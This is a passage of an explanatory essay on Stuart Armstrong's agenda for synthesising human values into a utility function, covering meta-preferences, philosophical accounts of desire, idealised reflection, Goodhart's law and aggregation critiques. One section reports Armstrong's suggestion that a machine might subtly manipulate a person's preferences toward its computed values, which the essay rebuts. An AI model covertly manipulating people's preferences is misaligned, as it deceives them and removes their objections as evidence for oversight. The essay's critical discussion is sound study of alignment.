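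Armstrong also gives the robot an identity preference by adding a second robot that does the same job. Before they start, the first robot cares equally about what each of them will achieve. Once they are working, it wants to keep up with the other. Its utility is then roughly the smaller of twice its own achievement and the sum of both robots' achievements. If it has achieved 10 and the other robot 30, these are 20 and 40, and only its own work can raise the smaller one. Once it has achieved 40 to the other's 30, they are 80 and 70, and work by either robot raises its utility equally. If asked at the start, the robot would not predict that it would become competitive. But if it has a strong meta-preference for following the views it will hold later, the synthesis can still use the competitive version.

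Finally, purple cubes and purple eggs come down the belt. The robot could ignore them, count a purple cube as a fraction of a red one and scale the reward to match, or use the two spare bins for things in between. Armstrong doesn't claim any of these is the right way to extend the robot's preferences. The choice depends on how the machine learning extends its concepts, on the designer's defaults, or on the robot's meta-preferences.

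The example makes the arithmetic concrete but leaves out much of what would be hard with a person. Armstrong specified the robot's preferences and told the reader which differences were noise. For instance, the robot has a tiny preference, of weight 0.001, for some floor tiles over others, and he explicitly assumes that machine learning would recognise it as unimportant. People often disagree about whether a tiny preference is noise or a value, as in the case of the student whose offer followed her social security number.

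One commenter on the post doubted that answers to questions could supply the weights at all. People find it hard to use a scale consistently when some things matter thousands of times more than others, and they don't notice the difficulty. Averaging over many wordings would not remove an error that affects every answer the same way. The commenter wanted a model that could learn about such errors from evidence other than surveys.

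### An egg that is worth more on the belt

Before the meta-preferences removed the belt, the calculation gave eggs some odd values. The belt has four squares, and each step to the right is 1 worse than the last, so common sense suggests values of 0, −1, −2 and −3 for the squares and −4 for an egg that has left the room. The method instead gave 2, 1, 0 and −1 for the squares and −2 for leaving. These values imply that an egg on the first square is 2 better than an egg on the floor, though the robot has no such preference.

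The cause is the missing weight in the table. The robot compares squares of the belt with one another, and it compares bins with the floor, but for eggs it never compares the belt with anything else. The preferences therefore form two separate groups, and either group's values can all move up or down together without changing any comparison the robot makes. To get one utility function, Armstrong has to fix the groups' relative position, which he does by giving them the same average value. The average of 0, −1, −2, −3 and −4 is −2, while the bins and the floor average 0, so everything on the belt goes up by 2.

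When a reader asked why the averages should be equal, Armstrong replied that there was no information to distinguish the groups. That is a reasonable basis for a default, but equal averages are not neutral, because they make the value of the first square depend on the length of the belt. With ten squares instead of four, an egg on the first square would be worth 5 more than one on the floor, even though the robot's attitude to eggs had not changed.

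In this case the mistake does little harm. The robot can still lift eggs off the belt while they are in the room, so the values matter mainly when an egg leaves or time runs out. Even then, an egg in the right bin is worth far more. But with one time step left and no bin in reach, a robot following this function would put an egg down on the first square of the belt rather than on the floor, which the function would score as a gain.

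Armstrong calls the belt values ugly and unjustified, and adds that the robot agrees, since its own meta-preference deletes them. They are deleted only because he gave the robot that meta-preference. Without it, the robot would have kept them, and the final utility function would not have distinguished them from the values that came from real comparisons.

People have gaps like this too. A woman may have clear preferences among jobs and among friendships but never have weighed a job against a friendship. Asking her a short hypothetical question could supply the missing comparison, but it might create the preference rather than reveal it. If her values are incommensurable, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests some may be, she will have no answer. The method would then treat her average job and her average friendship as equally valuable, and a machine deciding whether she should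 move to another city for work would use that exchange rate as if it were hers.

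## Why should a preference about preferences change what counts as a person's values?

Armstrong's robot lost its preferences about the conveyor belt because another of its preferences opposed them. A designer can decide to calculate a robot's values this way, but doing the same for a person needs a justification, because a meta-preference may remove something she cares about a great deal. Since the 1970s, philosophers have argued about what could give a preference this authority, mostly in debates about free will.

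### The unwilling addict

In a 1971 essay that Watson (1982) reprinted in the anthology *Free Will*, Harry Frankfurt compared two drug addicts. Both want the drug, both may also want to refrain, and both give in whenever the craving comes. One hates his addiction and fights it, because he wants to act on his desire to refrain. Frankfurt calls this kind of want a second-order volition. The other addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which desire he acts on. He may be clever about getting the drug, but he never asks whether he wants to be the sort of person who takes it.

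On Frankfurt's account, the unwilling addict identifies with his desire to refrain and withdraws from his craving, so he can say that the craving is not really his own even though he has it. If Frankfurt is right, a learner could use second-order volitions to distinguish between two people who take the same drug equally often.

A system that learns values from meta-preferences would have to distinguish wanting to have a desire from wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who wants to feel a craving for a drug so that he can understand his patients, but has no wish to take it. If the system gave more weight to his taking the drug because he said "I want to want this drug", it would get his values badly wrong.

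The economist Amartya Sen had a similar idea. Economists usually give each person one ranking of the options, and Sen doubted that a single ranking could represent a person's interests, welfare, idea of what should be done and actual choices. *Rational Fools* (1977) proposes a richer structure that includes metarankings, which are rankings of preference rankings. Sen thought the richer structure was necessary because people sometimes act from commitment, doing what they think is right even when it makes them no better off.

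Suppose a woman always orders steak. She ranks steak first for taste, then fish, then lentils. For health, she ranks fish first, then lentils, then steak. Out of concern for animals, she ranks lentils first, then fish, then steak. She would most like to live by the ranking based on concern for animals, then by the one based on health, and least of all by the one based on taste. A learner who knows this metaranking, and not just that "she wishes she didn't want steak", can infer that she would be glad of help in choosing fish if she can't manage lentils.

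Her orders alone do not reveal any of this. *Revealed Meta-Preferences* (Silva-Leander, 2024) looked for rules that connect observed choices with underlying preferences when people do not consistently maximise utility. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that any such rule would be a normative assumption, since a woman who always orders steak could have any metaranking.

### Only another desire

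Gary Watson objected that a second-order volition is itself just a desire. Suppose the addict wants his wish to refrain to win, but part of him also wants to be a rebel who follows his cravings. Watson asked why the addict must care which of these second-order desires prevails. He could be a wanton about them. Second-order desires only add to the number of desires in conflict.

A third-order desire could settle a conflict between second-order desires, but the same question arises about that desire, and so on without end. Frankfurt had seen this problem and replied that when someone commits himself decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question to ask. Watson thought this was either arbitrary, because the person simply refuses to go on, or an admission that commitment matters rather than the order of the desire. People can also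 commit themselves directly to a course of action without first considering their desires.

Frankfurt tried to answer the charge of arbitrariness in a later essay, "Identification and Wholeheartedness". Someone who adds up a column of figures and checks the total can stop without being arbitrary if he is confident that more checking would give the same result. Similarly, a person identifies wholeheartedly with a desire when he has no reservations about it and believes that further accurate inquiry would not change his mind.

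This explains why the regress can stop, but if it is right, so is much of Watson's point. A preference's importance now depends on how the person holds it, so a learner would have to look for reservations instead of counting levels. The comparison with arithmetic is also imperfect, because a column of figures has a correct total whatever anyone believes about it, while Armstrong doubts that there is a correct answer about a person's values.

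*Desires and Beliefs* (2014) gives another reason to doubt that higher-order desires are what make an attitude someone's own. People can feel estranged from their beliefs as well as their desires. A nervous passenger may be unable to stop believing that her plane will crash, even though she thinks the belief is absurd. But it seems unpromising to say that a belief is her own only if she wants to have it.

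Watson's account separates valuing from desiring. In his examples, a mother has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly wants to hit his opponent in the face with his racquet. Neither sees any good in the act, not even a small good outweighed by other considerations. This is a difficulty for any method that adds up preferences by strength. Such a method would count the urge in favor of the act unless it set the urge's weight to zero, and a machine using it might look for a harmless way to satisfy the urge.

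For Watson, a person's values are the aims and principles she would put forward, in a "cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as making for a good and defensible life. People usually ask what is worth doing rather than which of their desires they should act on. The unwilling addict judges that a life without the drug is better, and he wants to act on his desire to refrain because of that judgement. His second-order volition gets its authority from the judgement.

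This also changes where the regress stops. A person can reject some of her values only on the basis of others, so she can never reject them all at once, and no single top-level value has to support the rest. But Watson saw that the citizens of *Brave New World*, whose rulers condition them from birth, might have all the second-order volitions Frankfurt requires, and he admitted that his own account had the same problem with values that came from indoctrination.

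### Strength instead of rank

In Armstrong's agenda, a higher-order preference does not automatically override other preferences, so a strong love can still count among a person's values despite a vague wish to be more principled. For example, a woman may half believe that she ought to care about everyone equally without wanting a machine to weaken her love for her husband.

Armstrong gives meta-preferences a special role by letting them reweight other preferences. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, has questioned this kind of privilege. If a man wants a colleague to suffer and also wants not to want it, he has two desires, and Carlsmith asks why the second should abolish the first. Armstrong's reason is that meta-preferences seem to be a crucial feature of human beings, so a method for synthesising human values should treat them as a separate type. This is a normative assumption, though a reasonable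 one.

Suppose we judge by strength, and Frankfurt's addict has a craving with a weight of 8 and a wish to stay clean with a weight of 5. If his wish not to be ruled by the craving has a strength of 4, it reduces the craving's weight to 4, and a machine serving the result would help him stay clean. If it has a strength of only 2, the craving's weight is still 6, and the machine would help him get the drug. For Frankfurt, the addict has sided with his wish to stay clean in both cases. Cravings are very intense, so without a strong meta-preference, an addict's U_H would be mostly about the drug.

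### When the meta-preference is the mistake

Suppose a man is attracted to other men but was raised to be ashamed of it. His attraction has a weight of 8, his wish for a conventional marriage has a weight of 5, and his shame, a wish not to feel the attraction, has a strength of 4. The sums are the same as for the addict with the stronger wish, so the machine would steer him away from the people he could love. If his shame had a strength of 8, the machine would delete the attraction altogether. Armstrong's rule gives some protection against weak misguided meta-preferences, but shame learned in childhood can be very strong.

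A learner could start by examining the beliefs behind the meta-preference. *Wanting to Want*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses Mimi, who wishes she did not want heroin, and Larry, who wishes he were not gay. One commenter suggested that Mimi would probably mind her desire much less if heroin did not ruin her health or sap her motivation. A learner could ask her whether that is true. If she said yes, her answer would show that she objects to what heroin does to her life.

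The same method would help with Larry if he believed, say, that gay men never have lasting relationships. The agenda discounts preferences that rest on false beliefs, so it would discount his wish to be different. But he might still be ashamed after correcting every factual error. The commenter judged him mistaken on the principle that consensual sex and romance are good unless they seriously interfere with something more important. Many people would agree, but the principle is the commenter's, not Larry's. A learner that applied it would be attributing someone else's values to Larry, much as liberals and conservatives attributed their own values to a stranger's "true self".

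Watson's essay suggests another test. Someone may feel guilty at the thought of divorce because of her upbringing, even though she sees no justification for staying married. She may say that divorce is wicked, but if she would not defend that claim in a calm moment, Watson would not count it among her values. A learner could therefore ask the ashamed man whether he thinks there is anything wrong with men loving men, and whether he would want a younger brother to feel as he does. If he says no to both, the shame is something he suffers from, like the addict's craving.

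The test doesn't catch everyone. Watson contrasts a celibate, who thinks sex is good but gives it up for something better, with a man who believes his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil. Unlike the celibate, the second man sees no loss in giving up sex, and he may be calm and sincere about it. If he would defend his view in a cool hour, his condemnation is one of his values by Watson's definition.

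Charles Taylor, in another essay in the anthology, describes a man who overeats and sees his struggle as between dignity and degradation. A friend tells him that this sense of degradation is only a childish fear of punishment and that the real issue is his cholesterol. If the friend is right, the man should stop feeling ashamed, but he still has a reason to eat less cake. A learner that discounts a mistaken meta-preference should therefore not assume that the desire it opposed was fine. Taylor also allows that the friend may be wrong, and that giving up words like "dignity" may be a failure of nerve.

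A learner also can't decide whether the shame is one of the man's values just by knowing where it came from. His parents may have taught him kindness by the same methods, and nobody would discount his kindness for that reason. The learner can fairly discount shame that depends on a false belief or that the man himself disowns. But if he endorses the shame, the learner can call it an error only by applying someone else's values. The agenda would keep the shame among his values. Armstrong accepts that the U_H of a bigoted person will be bigoted, and the same presumably holds when the bigotry is against oneself.

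### Preferences that refer to themselves

Some meta-preferences apply to themselves. "Simple preferences should count for more" is a simple preference, so it increases its own weight. "I want my values to be complex" is also simple, so a method that applied it by penalising simple preferences would reduce its weight.

A small calculation shows what can go wrong. Let b be the weight that the first preference starts with and w the weight it ends up with. Suppose it raises the weight of every simple preference by half of w as a proportion, so that

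w = b × (1 + w/2).

If b = 1, the solution is w = 2, which doubles the preference's original weight. If b = 2, there is no solution, and applying the rule repeatedly gives weights of 4, 6, 8 and so on, until the preference for simplicity outweighs everything else the person cares about.

Suppose the second preference divides the weight of every simple preference, including itself, by 1 + w, where w is its own final weight. If its starting weight is b, then w = b / (1 + w), so a starting weight of 2 settles at 1. A stricter version, "ignore all simple preferences", never settles, because applying it means ignoring it, and then there is no longer any reason to ignore it.

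Armstrong's main remedy is to order meta-preferences, so that "simple preferences should count for more" can strengthen a simple preference about food or friendship but not itself. This guarantees an answer, but it may not be what the person meant, since she may have wanted her rule to cover everything. Armstrong would let meta-preferences control more of their own synthesis if someone found a method that always reached an answer and did not boost any preference through feedback. The example with b = 1 meets the first condition but fails the second. He expects that some theory of logical uncertainty, which assigns probabilities to claims that logic has settled but nobody has worked out, could handle outright contradictions.

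Armstrong worries more about people's tendency to reject values just because someone has imposed them. If a machine announces "this is what you really prefer", the person answers "no!". This amounts to the preference "reject any U_H that any synthesis process computes". If the method let that preference decide the outcome, it would rule out every possible result, including those the person would otherwise have liked. He thinks nearly everyone has this preference to a weak degree.

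Ordering the levels does not remove the difficulty. Armstrong doesn't let preferences about the synthesis dictate the outcome, so the person's preference can't veto the calculation, but she will still object when she hears the result. He compares her objection to people's preferences about how they achieve something, as when a chess player wants to win by a clever move rather than through her opponent's blunder. The person may accept the contents of U_H and dislike only the way she got it.

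If so, it makes sense to involve the person in constructing her values, as Armstrong suggests, crediting the idea to Tim Genewein. The machine could propose a first version and then refine it with her. She can influence the result because there is no correct answer for her to distort.

He even suggests that, if everyone were confident that U_H was fairly safe, we might want the machine to subtly manipulate her preferences towards U_H. When a commenter on the agenda asked why, Armstrong replied that people's preferences are inconsistent, so a person would tend to insist that her true preferences differed slightly from whatever the machine had found. The manipulation would compensate for these rebellious impulses, which could otherwise make U_H unstable.

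The commenter asked why the machine should not let her have those moments and alter U_H if she thinks she wants that. Over time she might learn that being capricious did not serve her well. But if she discovered the manipulation, she would have more reason to rebel and less reason to trust the machine.

The commenter has the stronger argument, partly because the person's own reaction is one of the few ways to check U_H when there is no correct answer to compare it with. Her "no" may be a reflex, but it may also be the first sign that the machine gave her shame too much weight or left out something she loves. If the machine manipulated her into agreeing, it would remove this evidence whether or not her objection was sound, and her later agreement would show only that the manipulation had worked.

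### What a person would want after ideal reflection

A popular alternative defines a person's values as what an idealised version of her would value, usually one who knows all the relevant facts, reasons well and has had time to think. This seems to deal with both shame and self-reference. The ashamed man might recognise that his upbringing had misled him, and a woman with contradictory meta-preferences might think until she had resolved them. The agenda instead relies on short questions to people as they are now, partly because Armstrong thinks that people's values may drift at random if they reflect for a very long time. It will produce a more idealised U_H only for people whose existing meta-preferences strongly favour values closer to a philosophical ideal.

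Carlsmith had used the idealised definition as his best guess about what makes things valuable, but then explained why he doubts it can give one authoritative answer. He compares people with Clippy, an imaginary robot with a slot in its program for the goal "maximise paperclips". An engineer could make Clippy far more intelligent and check that the slot still contained the same goal. People have no such slot, and under the idealised definition their values are whatever the reflection produces, so no one can check whether the reflection preserved or replaced them.

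To know all the relevant facts, Carlsmith's idealised self might need a brain the size of a galaxy. He imagines this being showing him its favourite world, in which light bounces between tiny mirrors in patterns he lacks the concepts to understand. This world is not conscious, but the being says it is a bit like happiness. The being also tells him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith sees no obvious way to tell whether the being has discovered something precious or has simply become an alien.

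More ordinary cases raise the same doubt. Suppose a novel with no false statements or bad logic turns altruists into egoists. An idealised altruist who reads it will say it opened her eyes, while one who avoids it will say it brainwashes people. The order of experiences may matter too. For example, someone might fall in love with a libertarian who reads the Stoics and end up with opinions he would never have formed if he had met someone else first.

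Someone therefore has to choose which kind of reflection counts. Carlsmith considers three ways to do so:

- The facts might pick out the best procedure. But if knowing more about the world cannot tell a person what to want for its own sake, knowing everything will not tell her how to weigh a simple principle against a strong intuition.
- Her present attitudes might pick it. But she may be torn about how to reflect, just as she is torn about what she wants, and this option also makes it impossible for her to be wrong about the procedure.
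- Her idealised attitudes might pick it. This is circular, like choosing a voting system by a vote under the best voting system. Brainwashing would often pass, because its victims can come out grateful for it.

Adding more checking does not help either. If ten copies of a person think about a question for a thousand years, a hundred copies could think for longer and review their work. Frankfurt said that a wholehearted person can stop when she believes further inquiry would not change her mind. But Carlsmith's cases suggest that further inquiry might well change it, in different directions depending on how she inquired.

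He allows that many kinds of reflection may lead to the same conclusions, at least in part. For example, it is very unlikely that any remotely plausible version of him would want to spend his life eating bricks, so he can be confident that doing so would be a mistake. A commenter on his argument proposed improving oneself in small steps, with the person at each step approving the next, but expected this to lose much of its value once it had fixed the most obvious problems.

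Armstrong's agenda contains many arbitrary choices, and he similarly relies on the hope that different ways of making them will all lead to a U_H that avoids disasters. These versions of U_H could still differ greatly in what they imply for one person. The ashamed man's attraction would survive under some reasonable defaults but not under others. His idealised selves might disagree as well, since he could lose his shame if he read widely and moved to a tolerant city, but could come to hold it wholeheartedly if he spent the same years in prayer. Carlsmith concludes that no hypothetical self has authority over a person unless he chooses to give it some, so a machine that treated one of these futures as the man's real values would be making that choice for him.

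## Would acting on the resulting utility function be safe?

Nobody could compute U_H exactly, because its definition covers millions of answers to questions nobody will ever ask. A real machine would have to use an approximation, V_H. Armstrong thought V_H would probably differ greatly from U_H by most formal measures. He still expected a world run according to V_H to rank highly under U_H, because he thought the approximation would be good enough to avoid terrible outcomes.

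### Why a poor approximation might be good enough

Armstrong imagines a machine that ends all meaningful contact between people, because contact is sometimes painful and people prefer to avoid pain. Total loneliness is clearly not what most people's preferences favour. He argues that if this is clear to us, it must be even clearer to a very intelligent machine, which would therefore not make that mistake. The same reasoning covers any other failure that people would recognise as contrary to U_H. He adds that such arguments should be used with care.

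The argument does not cover failures that people would not recognise. Armstrong expects few of these, but the agenda includes a possible example, credited to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which people hand over one mental task after another to automated systems until nothing is left of the people themselves. Each step might satisfy everyone's preferences at the time, so a machine may never be able to detect that it is making an obvious mistake.

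The person's own preferences against disaster provide a second protection. Suppose a woman's preferences about pain, autonomy and personal growth, badly extended to strange situations, added up to a reason to kill everyone. She almost certainly also has a strong preference that nobody kill everyone, which would count against that result. Whether it prevails depends on its weight, and the agenda generally gives less weight to preferences about extreme situations, such as human extinction. A designer would have to make sure that this rule did not weaken the preferences that guard against the worst outcomes.

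Armstrong says U_H could be a disaster even though it is by definition a synthesis of someone's preferences, because some concerns do not fit the form of a partial preference. One example is the fear of a "siren world", which looks wonderful to anyone who inspects it but is terrible. He would therefore keep a few criteria outside the synthesis and have people or an AI check the finished U_H against them. He also suggests testing the procedure in complicated artificial environments, where designers can compare the results with what they expected.

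### Knowing what people want without acting on it

One reader of the agenda objected that the argument about loneliness wrongly relies on the AI's intelligence. As the reader understood the proposal, a separate procedure computes a utility function, which the AI then receives. If so, the AI's intelligence cannot help get the function right.

Suppose the procedure mistakenly gives a painless life alone a score of 8 and an ordinary life among friends a score of 5. A machine that receives this function may predict better than any psychologist that people would hate the result, but it would still isolate them because its goal is to maximise the function.

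Armstrong replied that he had been describing what a smart AI could do with even an approximate version of U_H. The reader took this to mean that the AI does the approximating. If the ideal synthesis is a good definition of human preferences, an AI trying to work out its result should not settle on a function with flaws humans could identify. The reader asked how to give an AI this task. Armstrong said that one would give the AI a grounding for the symbols, the definition, and some valid ways to approximate the definition. When the reader asked why anyone should be confident that the ideal synthesis captures what people care about, Armstrong pointed to the rest of the agenda and agreed that both questions needed more research.

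This reply makes the argument work by changing the machine's goal. V_H is now the machine's current estimate of U_H, which it replaces whenever it finds a better one. But the machine must already be aiming at U_H as people defined it, understand the terms of the definition as they meant them, and prefer accurate estimates to convenient ones. Even then, it would reproduce any mistake in the definition. If the synthesis gives a man's shame too much weight, a more intelligent machine would calculate that weight more accurately without correcting it.

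In another discussion, a critic asked whether a superintelligent system would know what people wanted even if its builders had never thought about preferences. Armstrong said it would not. It could know what people say they want, or what they would agree to after reflection, but "what humans want" is undefined until someone adds a normative assumption. His answer follows from the theorem about behaviour, but it also limits his argument about loneliness, because a failure that is clear to us will be clear to a machine only if the machine judges it by our standard. In *Ultra-simplified research agenda*, a condensed restatement, he therefore says that designers will have to deliberately give machines a human theory of mind. He cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that abilities people use effortlessly are often very hard to program.

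### Optimising an imperfect measure

Even a good estimate of human values can become unreliable when a machine optimises it. According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being good once someone makes it a target. For example, test scores may show how much pupils have learned until a school starts teaching only what is on the test.

An estimate can be very accurate on average and still lead to disaster. Suppose a machine compares a million plans and values all but one correctly. The best of these is worth 50. The remaining plan is worth −1,000, but the machine estimates its value at 100. The average error is only about a thousandth of a point, but if the machine chooses the plan with the highest estimate, it will always pick the bad one, which it would almost never pick at random.

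The agenda mentions an argument that such problems disappear if the machine takes proper account of its uncertainty, but acknowledges that others dispute this. A small example shows how the argument works. A machine divides 100 hours between painless solitude, x, and company, y. The woman it serves values both, and each extra hour of either is worth less to her than the one before. Her utility is

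U = ln x + ln y.

If a machine gives these two terms weights a and b, the best split of the hours is a to b. The table shows what happens when the machine makes different assumptions about her.

| What the machine assumes | Solitude | Company | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both count equally (the truth) | 50 hours | 50 hours | 7.82 |
| Solitude counts twice as much | 67 hours | 33 hours | 7.71 |
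| Solitude counts, and there is a 10 percent chance that company counts equally | 91 hours | 9 hours | 6.72 |
| Only solitude counts | 100 hours | 0 hours | Below any number |

Getting the weights wrong by a factor of two does her very little harm, but leaving out company altogether is catastrophic. If the machine assigns a 90 percent probability to company not mattering, it still preserves nine hours of company because of the remaining uncertainty.

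That protection depends on diminishing returns. If every hour were worth as much as the last, the machine would value an hour of solitude at 1 and an hour of company at only 0.1, so it would spend all 100 hours on solitude. The machine must also give some probability to the possibility that company matters, because caution cannot protect a value to which it gives a probability of zero.

Armstrong thinks human values mostly have diminishing returns. In a 2022 interview on the AXRP podcast, he said that most people have no defined value for the *Mona Lisa* in human lives, but that most of the answers they might give lead neither to a world without art nor to one without people. He suggested combining possible versions of someone's values conservatively, for instance by adding their logarithms, though he called this a placeholder for a full method.

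The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, asked about versions that directly oppose each other. Suppose that in one version a man always wants his bank balance to be high, and in another he wants it high until the record of Bitcoin transactions reaches a certain length, and low from then on. After that point the two versions agree on nothing, so no compromise is possible. Armstrong answered that a preference that will later reverse should leave some trace beforehand, such as the man saying that he plans to cash out, and that without one the machine should ignore the reversal. He conceded that conservative combination doesn't work for strictly opposed values. It could combine a wish for human flourishing with a wish for paperclips, but not with a wish for extreme suffering.

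The reversed account of a person in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem attributes to them exactly the opposite preferences from the sensible account. If a machine assigns equal probability to the two accounts, the values they give to each outcome cancel out. Being cautious about this uncertainty does not help. The machine needs a normative assumption that makes the reversed account much less likely.

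In an online exchange, one critic predicted that human values would differ enough from anything a machine could measure to cause serious failures, even under favourable conditions. The other participant said the critic had asserted this without arguing for it. The example above supports neither view in general, because the result depends on which mistakes the machine makes and how the person's values behave at the extremes.

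Charlie Steiner, who has written at length about Goodhart's law in value learning, agrees with Armstrong that human preferences are underdefined and that this explains part of the problem. If there is no exact true value, we cannot describe every failure as a gap between that value and a measure of it. Steiner attributes to Armstrong the idea that people can then just pick something that seems good to them. But he is less interested than Armstrong in building imperfect models of people with existing tools, and more interested in finding methods that could learn the whole structure of such models.

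### Values in unfamiliar worlds

The reader who valued positive conscious experience but could not tell which physical systems had it raised another safety problem. The agenda proposes to extend preferences with standard machine learning, such as programs that group similar cases. Grouping can show that one preference resembles another, but it can't show whether a computer simulation of a person feels anything. The reader suggested that philosophy is how people extend concepts like conscious experience, and that we might be able to teach a machine to do philosophy if we better understood what it involves.

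Armstrong replied that this was a problem of symbol grounding, but that only moves the problem to another part of the agenda without making it less dangerous. Suppose a machine is running a billion simulated people. Switching them off would be a massacre if they are conscious, but if they are not, keeping them running may waste resources that real people need. His argument about obvious failures does not help here, because nobody knows which choice would be the failure.

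Another reader asked what U_H takes as its input. A utility function has to score states of the world, so someone must decide what counts as a state and whether it includes the AI's own workings. Some designs let a machine learn its model of the world, but the reader doubted that this would work for Armstrong's proposal, in which the utility function is fixed from the start. A machine that came to describe the world in new terms would have to translate its old goal into those terms.

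Steiner argues in *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* that training a machine only to predict people well pushes it towards more detailed descriptions than people use, and that these may lead to different choices in new situations. For example, someone who says she wants to stay healthy doesn't specify the state of each organ. With today's technology, wanting to be healthy and wanting to keep one's organs in their present state lead to much the same choices. With better technology, someone who wants to be healthy might happily become a cyborg, while someone who wants to keep her organs as they are would refuse.

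A commenter replied that capable AI will need to generalise well anyway, so researchers might not need special methods for human values. The machine could list every reasonable way of extending what it had learned, invent cases where these give different answers, and ask the person about them. For example, it could ask the woman whether she would accept an artificial heart.

Steiner answered that generalising well can mean several things. For example, a program that learns to convert handwritten numbers from 0 to 20 into binary may do well on new handwriting of those numbers but fail on 33. He also did not trust people's answers about the distant future, because people contradict themselves, think too briefly and want to protect their self-image. The commenter objected that if no person's judgement is good enough, there is no hope of building a safe machine. Asking questions seems promising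 for cases that a person can picture, such as an artificial heart. It seems much less promising for a future that she could not understand from a short question, and the agenda rules out long questions.

Steiner also distrusts meta-preferences, which is a more serious problem for Armstrong because meta-preferences can change how the synthesis treats all the preferences below them. People often make claims about how to reason about values that would be disastrous if a machine acted on them, so each extra step that relies on such claims makes Steiner trust the machine less. For example, a man who sincerely says that consistency matters above all may never have considered which attachments he would have to give up for it.

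### Whether a safe machine needs U_H at all

In the Alignment Newsletter of July 2019, Rohin Shah, who had worked on learning people's biases from their behaviour, agreed with Steiner that the agenda relies too heavily on hand-designed parts. He also said that finding a utility function that an AI can safely optimise is neither necessary nor sufficient for making AI safe. The agenda sets out to solve at least five major open problems in philosophy rigorously enough to write the answers in code, and Shah preferred approaches that seemed more tractable. But he was glad that it aimed at a complete solution and brought so many of the problems together.

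Armstrong answers that any successful project will eventually have to solve these problems, though not necessarily explicitly. If people keep an AI contained and use it only as a tool, they can supply the missing judgement by choosing their questions carefully. As AIs become more powerful, they will put people in situations that nobody has faced before, where human judgement is less reliable. This may happen so gradually that nobody notices when human judgement is no longer enough. With a list of the problems, people would at least know what to watch for.

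This is a good reason to study human preferences, but it does not show that a machine must have a finished U_H before anyone can use it safely. In the discussion of the agenda's motivation, a critic imagined a theory of how to direct a machine's efforts towards helping a person without first defining her preferences. Another participant replied that this left "want" undefined, and that without a theory of preferences nobody could be sure the machine would avoid results people did not want. The critic thought that if anything was left undefined, it was words like "help" and "try", and doubted that defining "help" would require defining "want" first. They eventually agreed that some researchers should work on a theory of preferences, but still disagreed about whether a safe AI would need one.

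Readers also disagreed about whether a utility function is the right kind of object. *What are we assuming about utility functions?* separates several claims that people often conflate. One is that the first AI with general human-level abilities will behave as if it were maximising a utility function. Another is that AIs will behave more and more like this as they surpass people. A third is that utility functions are often a useful model of human preferences, even though people hardly seem to pursue goals in some experiments. Someone can accept the third claim without accepting the other two. Armstrong needs a further claim, that a utility function is a good thing to give a powerful machine. His main reason is that utility functions are stable, but that stability would also preserve any mistakes in them.

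The reader who pointed out that no "actual preferences" exist to check U_H against found this liberating. On this view, U_H is part of the machine's model of a person, and the aim is to model people as they want to be modeled, so there can be no final test of accuracy. Designers could still look for other signs of trouble, such as results that the person rejects, outcomes that nearly everyone regards as terrible, or large changes in U_H from a small change in the method.

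### What the synthesis leaves in

The procedure removes the effects of false beliefs, but cruelty that doesn't depend on a factual mistake can remain. Suppose a man wants to humiliate his brother because he wrongly believes the brother robbed him. Once the machine had corrected this belief, his U_H would not include the wish. If he instead enjoys humiliating his brother, his U_H will include the wish unless his meta-preferences oppose it strongly enough. A machine that represented his preferences perfectly could still endanger his family.

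Whether other people's preferences would restrain the machine depends on how it combines them, which the agenda deliberately leaves open. Armstrong had considered three ways in *Combining individual preference utility functions*. The simplest is to add up everyone's utility functions, weighted by intensity, but this can give a majority too much power. If 100 villagers each want a woman to follow their religion with a strength of 2, and she wants to leave it with a strength of 50, their preferences outweigh hers by 200 to 50.

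The second way is to ignore preferences about other people. The woman can then leave her religion, but the machine will also ignore her neighbours' wish that everyone have basic human rights. The third is to remove only anti-altruistic preferences, such as wanting others to suffer. This would deal with the cruel brother, but it might not help the woman, since the villagers may believe that their religion is good for her. It is also hard to tell which preferences are anti-altruistic. Wanting higher status seems acceptable, but it is hard to separate from wanting others to have lower status. Armstrong would still allow punishment that deters crime or compensates a victim, but not punishment for the sake of abstract justice. He thought people might settle on this compromise if they negotiated, because they often care more about their own lives than about controlling other people's.

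A commenter proposed rescaling everyone's preferences before adding them. On each person's scale, their favourite world would score 0, and the worlds that would result if a randomly chosen person ruled would normally average −1. Someone who claimed to feel everything a million times more strongly than others would then gain nothing by it. The commenter admitted that the combined result can change abruptly in some cases.

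U_H also describes a person at one time, while many people see moral growth as part of who they are. Some growth needs no change in basic values. Someone who wants people to flourish might become an anarchist if they learned that anarchism achieves this. Armstrong found it harder to allow for deeper change. A setting that made people slowly less selfish would feel like a cheat, because everyone would know where they would end up. Real openness to change would mean pursuing current values less efficiently, and he suggested treating this as a sacrifice that some people would willingly make.

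### Learning norms and negotiating roles

Armstrong's procedure starts from fixed defaults, which strong meta-preferences can then change. Abram Demski has instead proposed learning norms without fully trusting feedback at any level. A child learning grammar, for example, hears sentences that contain mistakes, corrections that are sometimes wrong, and rules that skilled speakers break. She can learn to speak well without fully trusting any of them, because each gives her some evidence about the others.

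For the student with the expensive chocolates, such a learner would treat her offer, her regret and her views about when regret is reliable as evidence that it might later reinterpret. This could help with the ashamed man, because the learner would not treat any single confident statement about his desires as final. But it still needs an initial way to weigh the evidence, and the theorem about behaviour applies to that choice too. If every source of feedback shares the same mistake, the learner will not find it by comparing them.

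In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preferences as the target, arguing that they do not capture the rich meaning of human values. A ranking may show that a woman prefers one friend to another, but not that she admires the first friend's honesty. Her admiration involves ideas about trust and respect as well as a liking for true statements. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also dispute that expected utility theory sets the standard for how people or AIs ought to choose. This challenges Armstrong more directly than the familiar point that people often break the theory's rules.

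Their alternative is to align an AI with standards appropriate to its social role, such as that of an assistant, which the people it affects would negotiate. This handles cruelty better than an individual U_H does. A human assistant should refuse to help her employer torment his brother, however much he would enjoy it, and the same standard could apply to an AI. This approach also avoids having to put everything the employer values on one scale. However, people must still agree on the standards, and those with little power may have little influence on them. An assistant's role also wouldn't settle what to do with a billion simulated minds, because nobody has negotiated standards for anything like that.

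### From synthesising preferences to extending concepts

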